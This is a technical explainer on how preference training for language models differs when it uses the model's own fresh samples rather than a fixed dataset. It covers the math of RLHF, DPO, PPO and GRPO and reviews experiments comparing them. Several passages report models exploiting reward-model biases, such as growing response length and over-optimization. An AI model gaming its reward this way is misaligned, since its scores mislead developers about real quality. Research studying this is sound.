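# Why learning from a model's own samples changes what preference training instills

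## What is the difference between learning from one's own samples and learning from a fixed dataset?

Preference training adjusts a machine-learning model using comparisons. A person or an automated judge marks the better of two outputs for the same input, such as two answers to a question, two images for a caption, or two attempts at a robot task. Training then makes outputs like the better one more likely. Language models usually go through this stage after pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text. The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached the general public with ChatGPT, as Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

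Preference training can compare outputs the model has just written or outputs somebody collected months earlier from other models. The judge can apply the same standards in both cases, but the training acts on different outputs, which could change what the model learns.

### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model assigns the probability

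$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything written before it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. That makes the model a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. To sample from the policy is to let it write, picking each token at random according to those probabilities. Every token it picks becomes part of the next state, so a model that trains on somebody else's responses also trains on somebody else's states.

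Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. Developers collect example responses and raise the probability of each one, token by token, by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The examples show the model what to do but not what to avoid.

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Such data is popular partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

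Turning pairs into a number to maximize takes an assumption about how judgements arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that chance, and the next derivation relies on this.

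A *reward model* estimates the hidden scores. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, and it can then score responses that no human has read.

RLHF uses those scores to pursue the following goal:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

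The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the KL divergence between the policy and the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

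The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the average is over responses the policy itself generates. The goal of RLHF is therefore defined over the model's own samples, but training procedures differ in whether they actually draw any.

### DPO: the same goal as a loss on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) draws none. It starts from the fact that, for any given reward, the best policy under the objective above has an exact formula:

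$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by an exponential in its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response, so the formula looks useless at first. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

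$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi^*(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \ln Z(x)\big].$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference in terms of two policies, with no separate reward model. Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far training has moved the log-probability of a response from its value in the reference model. Replacing the ideal $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$ and fitting it to the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss:

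$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$ for a single pair of responses. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) above its value in the reference model, which makes the response about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose it has also lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 1 nat, which makes that response about 0.37 times as likely. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.55$. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

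The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. That weight was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.43. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get a weight above 0.5. The loss would also be 0.55 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one's by 4. The margin would still be 0.3, but the probability lost by both responses would have gone to other responses, which the loss never evaluates.

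The DPO loss averages over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, whereas the RLHF objective averages over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss can be computed on pairs from any source, but how closely the result matches the RLHF optimum depends on which responses the pairs include. In their original outline, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model and ask humans to compare them. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. If the model behind such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the data and the model being trained.

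### PPO and GRPO: scoring fresh samples

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for RLHF, estimates the average in the objective by sampling. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them, with a deduction for drift from the reference model. A second network, the value model, predicts at each token what the score will be, and the outcome minus this prediction is the *advantage* $A$. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then generates a new batch of responses.

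Several updates may use the same batch, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when sampled.

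*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in that paper, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

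Methods that train on the policy's own samples cannot directly reward a response that the policy did not produce. But when training makes a new kind of response common, that response appears in the next batch and gets a score. Offline DPO has no such step, so if the policy starts producing a kind of response that appears nowhere in the preference pairs, no label addresses it.

### Four choices inside one contrast

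PPO learns from the model's own samples and ordinary DPO learns from a fixed dataset, but the two methods also differ in three other ways.

The first difference is whether the outputs came from the model being trained. The same dataset can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used outputs from the model aya-3B as on-policy data for tuning aya-3B itself and as off-policy data for tuning another model, EuroLLM-9B.

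How often new outputs replace old ones is a separate choice and a matter of degree. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) distinguishes offline training from purely on-policy training, which uses each sample immediately and only once, and describes a batched approach between them. Even PPO is rarely purely on-policy. Lambert describes policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, as on-policy in derivation but slightly off-policy in practice. Large training systems generate text on some processors and update the model on others, so the samples come from an older version of the model. Even with identical parameters, the two parts of the system can compute slightly different probabilities.

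New responses can't be labelled in advance, and asking humans to judge them at every step costs too much, so methods that refresh their samples frequently almost have to use an automated judge. In online DPO, proposed by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, the current model writes two responses, a language model picks the better one, and the current model is trained on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) samples several responses, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest with the lowest. The judge can also become outdated. *D2PO* (2024) points out that many methods are online with respect to the policy but not the preferences, because the reward model learned from comparisons of an earlier model's outputs. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a remedy, continually retraining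 the reward model on the policy's recent samples mixed with 10% older data.

The choice of loss is independent of where the samples come from. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a survey built on this separation, and DPO run online is the clearest example of it. Even the SFT loss works on fresh samples. The policy writes answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the policy trains on the rest.

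| Method | Who produced the outputs | How often they are refreshed | Who labels them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Humans or other models, as a rule | Never | Nobody compares them; every example counts as good | Negative log-probability of the example |
| Offline DPO | Usually other models | Never | Humans or an AI judge, before training | DPO loss on pairs |
| DPO on own fixed samples | The model itself, before training | Never | Humans, an AI judge or a rule, before training | DPO loss on pairs |
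| Online DPO | The current model | Every step or every batch | A reward model or an AI judge, during training | DPO loss on pairs |
| PPO | The current model, or a version a few updates old | Every batch | A reward model, during training | Clipped advantage objective |

Offline DPO and PPO differ in every column of the table, so a result that favours one over the other is weak evidence about the effect of sampling. Comparing neighbouring rows is more informative. Comparing offline DPO with DPO on the model's own fixed samples isolates the effect of where the responses come from, provided that the same judge labels both sets. Moving from the model's own fixed samples to online DPO changes how often the samples are refreshed, and usually the judge too. Comparing online DPO with PPO, using the same reward model, comes close to testing the loss alone.

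A careful comparison of online and offline training has to control for who or what labels the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for both and trained the judge of the fresh responses on the same preference pairs that the offline version learned from directly. The online version still performed better.

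### What the words mean

Researchers use "online" and "on-policy" inconsistently. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that in classical reinforcement learning, an on-policy method learns only from what the current policy generated and discards the data after each update, while an off-policy method can reuse old experience. Zhao and colleagues use "on-policy" only to describe where the outputs came from, and note that "offline" in reinforcement learning normally refers to a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues call a method "online" if feedback arrives in real time. They concede that the terms "lack a unified definition", and report that some researchers call RLHF offline whenever its reward model stays fixed.

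The terminology is most confusing for responses that a model wrote before its own preference training began. Gao and colleagues class them as off-policy from the first update onward, and *DeepSeekMath* calls them offline. "On-policy" can also have a much looser meaning than it does in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that the makers of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, used preference data that was "on-policy" in the sense that it combined some responses from the model they were tuning with a larger pool from other models.

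From here on, the terms have fixed meanings, whatever word a given study prefers:

- An *on-policy sample* is an output drawn from the current version of the model in training. A lag of a few updates, as in PPO, still counts.
- *Offline data* is a set of outputs that somebody fixed before training started, whoever produced them.
- *Own fixed samples* are offline data that the model itself produced before training and that nobody refreshes.
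- *Off-policy data* is any output that the current model did not produce. It may come from another model, a human or an older version of the same model.
- *Online* training keeps drawing new samples from the model as the model changes.

A fixed dataset of the model's own samples is a borderline case. The samples are on-policy at the first training step and, strictly speaking, off-policy after that, though for a while they still closely resemble what the model would write.

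## How large is the gap in text models, and how fresh must the samples be?

The early comparisons favoured online training but changed several things at once. Guo and colleagues' online DPO changed both the samples and the labeller. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked on PPO's implementation and found it ahead of DPO, but the two methods differ in their loss and labels as well as their samples.

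### A test that changed only the samples

Tang and colleagues designed their experiment to remove those differences. They took four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarization dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. To stand in for human raters, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original comparisons. A preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that the first is better. They used the golden model to relabel every pair and treated its labels as the truth for the rest of the experiment.

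The offline arm trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size. Its policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result. The golden model did not label any of these responses for training. An online win would be less surprising in most reinforcement learning, where the learner gets the true reward from its environment. Here the online policy had only the proxy's imperfect imitation of labels that the offline policy trained on directly.

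Both arms used a loss called IPO, a relative of DPO. In the notation of the previous section, it is

$$\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the standard runs, the loss reaches zero when training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats relative to the rejected one's. Beyond that point the loss rises again, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling.

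Tang and colleagues compared the quality of the two arms' policies at equal KL divergence from the starting SFT model. Training steps would be a poor way to match the arms, since one may move away from that model faster than the other. They measured quality as the win rate, judged by the golden model, against a fixed opponent that had itself trained online with the golden model as judge.

In both arms, quality first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The fall is due to over-optimization, in which the policy keeps improving on the measure it trains on while its quality declines. The online policies were generally better at the same KL divergence, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The gap in peak quality was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

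Tuning does not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, but they ran online training with a single setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. They did not equalize compute, though, and online training needs more of it, both to generate text and to train the proxy.

### Explanations that Tang and colleagues tried

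Online training may do better than offline training because its data come from a whole series of policies and so are more varied. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved everything an online run had generated and trained a new policy on it offline. Replaying the batches in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware, so the more informative test is to shuffle them. The new policy then gets the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but early in training it may train on pairs that only a much later policy would generate.

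Shuffling removed most of the advantage on three datasets, where the shuffled data did little better than the ordinary offline data. There, the samples were useful when they came from the policy as it was at that point in training, so their order mattered. On Chatbot Arena, however, shuffled training came close to the online result.

Poor data could also have explained the gap, because weak models may have written the responses in the public datasets. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that had written its training data. The theory behind IPO predicts instead that the trained policy will improve on whatever policy produced the data. That theory assumes the data could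 include any possible response, which Tang and colleagues suspect is false in practice.

A follow-up with mixed pairs suggests that offline training benefits most from text close to what the policy is already likely to write. One dataset paired responses from the SFT model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps, and another paired responses from step 800 with responses from step 4,000. The dataset that included SFT responses worked clearly better. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

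That finding also affects how to interpret the main comparison. The SFT model had been trained on both responses of every pair in the four datasets, so the public data already resembled its own writing, and Tang and colleagues treat those data as roughly equivalent to the model's samples. Their offline training was therefore close to training on a fixed set of the model's own samples. The gap they measured mostly reflects the failure to refresh those samples, and training on data from an unrelated model might well have done worse.

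The third candidate was accuracy at telling good responses from bad. One can use a policy as a judge by checking which of two responses training has made relatively more likely. On the preference dataset, offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy, while online policies scored just under 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, too, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

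The probabilities suggest how the two skills diverge. In every kind of run, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely over training, and the drop was steepest offline. The offline policies learned to rank pairs correctly largely by making the winner unlikely and the loser even more unlikely. This is the case in the previous section's worked example, where both responses become less likely and the loss still falls.

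The contrast between winner and loser doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better response of each pair, online training still won on two of three datasets. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training matched it and was slightly ahead at high KL divergence. Shuffled online data also did about as well as live online data under this loss. So how much order matters depends partly on the loss, and variety explains more of the gap when training only imitates winners.

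The last possible explanation was policy size. The gap between online and ordinary offline training persisted in policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, although it narrowed slowly with size. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay narrowed much faster on two of three tasks. Larger policies apparently learn more than smaller ones from the same responses in shuffled order.

The obvious weakness of all this evidence is that it comes from T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, which were not state of the art even in 2024. The judge that defined quality was from the same family, and the evaluation used prompts from the training set. The experiment is strong evidence that sampling by itself can matter, but far weaker evidence of how much it matters in a current chatbot. Tang and colleagues also present the gap as curves, which don't reduce to a single number.

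### Later measurements

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for a more modern model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, with DPO, and varied how often the copy of the model that generates responses received the latest weights. The schedules ranged from every training step to never, which amounts to training on a fixed set of the model's own samples. In between were "semi-online" schedules, which updated the copy every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

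The experiments covered two kinds of task, mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For chat, a reward model scored responses to real users' prompts, and each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring response. Every schedule used the same reward model, so the labeller stayed the same however fresh the samples were. The chat columns below show results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (a win rate corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, both judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

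| Training | New weights for the generator | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | Not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
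| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved more than half of the online improvement in mathematics, but only about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. The 23-point gap on AlpacaEval is by far the largest in the table, and it comes from the setting closest to ordinary preference training. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 30 points. The mathematics result is less certain because the gap on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, was smaller than the statistical errors of 5 to 7 points. The 5-point gap on Math500, a larger set, did exceed the error.

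Online DPO and GRPO finished close together despite their very different losses, which suggests that freshness mattered more here than the loss did.

The chat figures warrant some caution. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that the online and semi-online models wrote longer and longer responses, because the reward model favours length. They picked checkpoints by a length-corrected score and used benchmarks that partly control for length, but they acknowledge that the models may still exploit the reward model to some extent. Online training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, but they report no matching figure for an offline model, so we can't attribute the drop to online sampling. All the experiments started from the same model.

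In both Tang's experiment and this one, the model still learns from text that resembles its own. *CroCo*, from 2026, tested training on text from another model. In the main experiment, EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and DPO trained on pairs of the best response and one about two standard deviations below the average. The study covered seven European languages, each with training in that language alone and with training in all seven together, for 14 settings in total. The researchers then repeated the process with responses from aya-3B.

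EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14 settings when trained on its own samples, with an average gain of about 0.55 points across all 14. When trained on aya-3B's samples, it improved in 8, with an average gain of about 0.1 points. The difference is less than half a point on tests with baseline scores of roughly 47 to 68, which mainly cover reading comprehension, knowledge and language understanding. In Danish, aya-3B's samples produced the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with about 1.

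The experiment doesn't fully support *CroCo*'s claim that the difference comes from who wrote the data and not from the data's quality. Aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size, so it probably also wrote worse answers. Its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, was 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. At such a low temperature, the 64 responses to a prompt tend to be similar, so the chosen and rejected responses differ less. A fairer test would swap in an equally capable model at a temperature that gives equally varied answers.

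One result in the same study goes against the table above. On the Danish tasks, DPO on a fixed set of the model's own samples gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. But the online version chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and the paper calls the result only suggestive.

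The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. It can be over 20 points on open-ended chat judged by a language model, but a fraction of a point on tests of knowledge and comprehension, where preference training changes little anyway.

### How old can a sample be?

Tang and colleagues varied how much they shuffled their saved online data. Performance stayed about the same with a little shuffling but dropped substantially with more. Samples therefore don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

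The semi-online runs support this. In mathematics, training worked as well with a generator that fell up to 100 updates behind as with one that was always current. In chat, training became unstable at 100 updates with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used. At 10 updates, the chat model's Arena-Hard score was 7 points below the online one when GPT-4o was the judge, but almost the same when the older GPT-4 was.

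A sample's age should be measured by how much the current policy's probabilities differ from those of the version that generated it. The number of updates since then is a crude measure, because 100 updates at a small learning rate may change the policy far less than 10 at a large one.

Waiting for fresh samples wastes computing time. In synchronous training, generation stops while the policy updates, and the policy can't update until generation finishes. Asynchronous training runs both at once, but the policy then learns from samples that are one or more updates old. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes asynchronous training as standard for most large post-training runs, with speedups of two to three times.

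The usual way to correct for old samples is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $\rho$, the probability ratio that PPO tracks. A token that had probability 0.2 when sampled and has 0.3 now gets a weight of 1.5, because the current policy would produce it 1.5 times as often. For a single choice, the weighted average over old samples then equals the average over new ones, as long as the old policy could have produced everything the new one can.

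Small differences in token probability multiply over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than when it was sampled, the whole response gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such responses can dominate an update. Systems therefore often weight each token separately, cap the weights, or discard samples with extreme weights. *Stable Asynchrony* finds that such methods work at small lags but become unreliable at large ones, and adds further controls on the variance. These kept training stable on mathematics and general reasoning with samples 128 updates old. On a long task with tool use and a lag of two updates, training with these controls matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105.

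Even fresh samples can be off-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it compute slightly different numbers. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe this as a hidden off-policy gap in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a method called REINFORCE Zero, which makes both programs compute the same numbers and then uses importance sampling, with uncapped weights, to correct only for the samples' age.

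REINFORCE Zero ran with lags of 2 and 8 updates on mathematics and 64 on tasks where the model uses tools. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates and ran 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous version with the same matched software. Shen and colleagues argue that the error from old samples changes smoothly, so reweighting can correct it, while the error from mismatched software fluctuates and remains after reweighting. If they are right, some of the instability that people attributed to old samples was numerical error from mismatched software.

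Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate that problem or compensate for it. Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, argues that exact agreement would slow generation too much to be practical, and traces the instability to a small persistent bias that builds up with every update. His correction subtracts that bias. In experiments with old samples, combining it with importance sampling worked better than importance sampling alone. Shen and colleagues, however, report that exact agreement slowed generation by 8.7% for one large model, which is hardly prohibitive.

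These results are indirect evidence about preference training. They come from reasoning and tool use, where the reward usually comes from checking the outcome. That check is equally valid for old and new responses, but a learned judge is not. In Tang's experiment, the proxy preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. The usual DPO loss also has no importance weights, so it does not correct for a sample's age. The instability in chat at 100 updates may mean that preference training tolerates less delay, although the chat and mathematics runs used different settings.

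Even a generator that stays 64 updates behind keeps moving with the policy, whereas the distance between the policy and a fixed dataset can grow for as long as training continues. Common practice lies between the two. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes modern post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new responses, a reward model or language model scores them, and the model is then trained with DPO, with PPO or on the best responses.

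## If sampling adds no new human judgements, where can the gain come from?

In Tang's experiment, the online policy did better than the offline one, although its labels added no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) address this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

They base it on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $H$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the dataset of pairs and $R$ for the reward model fitted to it. Since $R$ depends on $H$ only through $D$,

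$$I(H;R) \le I(H;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Fitting the reward model can lose information about human preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot restore it. In principle, one could even compute the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples, by working backwards from every possible ending.

The inequality limits what a perfect learner could learn from the pairs. Real training learns less, and how much less can depend on the procedure.

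### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under idealized conditions, RLHF, which trains a reward model first, has the same set of optimal policies as direct fitting, whatever responses the dataset includes. The main condition is that every available reward model has a matching available policy whose log-probabilities equal its scores, and vice versa. Optimization must also be perfect. For simplicity, the first theorem sets $\beta = 1$ and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness.

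Direct fitting uses $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that best explains the pairs. Reward modelling fits the same formula to the same pairs with the same set of scoring functions, so it arrives at the same scores, $\hat r(x,y) = \ln \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest reward plus entropy. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$, which equals $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$, so it is the same policy that direct fitting found.

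Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and raters prefer the first 75% of the time. The reward model scores the first response $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points higher. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy then makes it three times as likely as the second, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences gives the same ratio.

A second theorem brings back the reference model and equates RLHF with DPO. It also requires that the available policies include those that would fit best without any restriction. Both theorems are about sets of optimal policies. Coverage theory becomes relevant when the preference pairs leave out some responses, because many policies can then fit the pairs equally well, and two training runs may end at different ones.

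### A test close to the theorem's conditions

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes agree in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, first through SFT and then on about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons.

The offline arm ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked. Both arms used the same loss and training settings. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the win rates, in percent over three random seeds, from the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The last two rows come from tests described below.

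| Training data and task | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO from the SFT model | Online DPO from the offline DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, 1.4B | 26.2 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| Human comparisons, 2.8B | 30.5 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| SFT model's own samples, GPT-4o labels, 1.4B | – | 56.8 | 58.8 | 65.2 |
| Two-word summaries, GPT-4o labels, 1.4B | 6.3 | 21.9 | – | 23.2 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes when both started from the SFT model. A second pass over the human comparisons raised the smaller offline policy only to 52.2%, while a round of online DPO raised the same policy to 59.3% without further human labels. The first version of the paper also scored the policies on the training objective, which combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference model. Online training improved that score too, so GPT-4o's preferences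 alone can't explain the gain.

Swamy and colleagues use "online DPO" to mean what this report calls DPO on the model's own fixed samples. To save computation, they sampled once from the starting policy and never refreshed the samples. Tang's experiment mainly measured the effect of refreshing, whereas this one shows a gain without it. The two arms also differ in how the pairs were chosen, not only in where the responses came from. The best and worst of 25 summaries may form a clearer contrast than two summaries from a human comparison.

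### Five explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels are only predictions from old data, so the samples add no new evidence about what people want. They did not test this objection experimentally, and it rules out only new information about preferences as the source of the gain. In Tang's shuffling experiment, changing the order of the same responses and labels removed most of their benefit on three of four datasets, so something besides information mattered.

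Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model, because its loss never evaluates responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything, since earlier studies added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap, and SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that both arms of their own experiment used the same regularizer. That last point is weak, because the proposed explanation is that the same regularizer can restrain a policy well when applied to its own samples and poorly when applied to samples from another source.

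Perhaps online training is an easier optimization problem. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added posts from the SFT dataset to online training, which nearly tripled the data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% in the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% in the larger. This is good evidence against a benefit from quantity alone. But all the added samples came from the starting policy, so samples from later policies could still make optimization easier.

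Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. In a maze, for example, a reward model could learn to recognize a successful route from a few examples, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the better of two summaries of each post, both from the SFT model. If variety explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk.

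The results in the third row of the table are mixed. Online DPO applied to the offline policy still gained 8.4 points. When online DPO started from the SFT model, however, its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods now trained on samples from the SFT model and only the labels differed. But the drop suggests that much of the 6.4-point lead came from the source of the responses, and that the 8.4-point gain depended on sampling from a policy that had already improved.

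The remaining explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. DPO also defines a reward, $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y)$, called its implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found that this implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues compared the two, along with a version of the implicit reward without the reference model. On held-out human comparisons, the smaller explicit model reached a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for the version without a reference and 0.526 for DPO.

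They then used each scorer to choose the best of up to 25 summaries generated by the SFT model or the offline DPO model. With enough candidates, the ranking was the same. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, but it leaves open why one scorer generalizes better, even on familiar data, when the scorers started from the same model and learned from the same pairs.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

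Swamy and colleagues attribute the gain to the *generation–verification gap*, the fact that for many tasks it is easier to recognize a good output than to produce one. For example, a model might name London as the capital of France but reject the statement that London is the capital of France (adapted from *The Future of Facts*, 2026). Similarly, a finished Sudoku is easy to check, but writing the first digit correctly requires knowing which digits still allow a valid grid.

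A language model faces the same difficulty at every token. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ a possible next token. The best policy under reward plus entropy chooses tokens according to

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \ln \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

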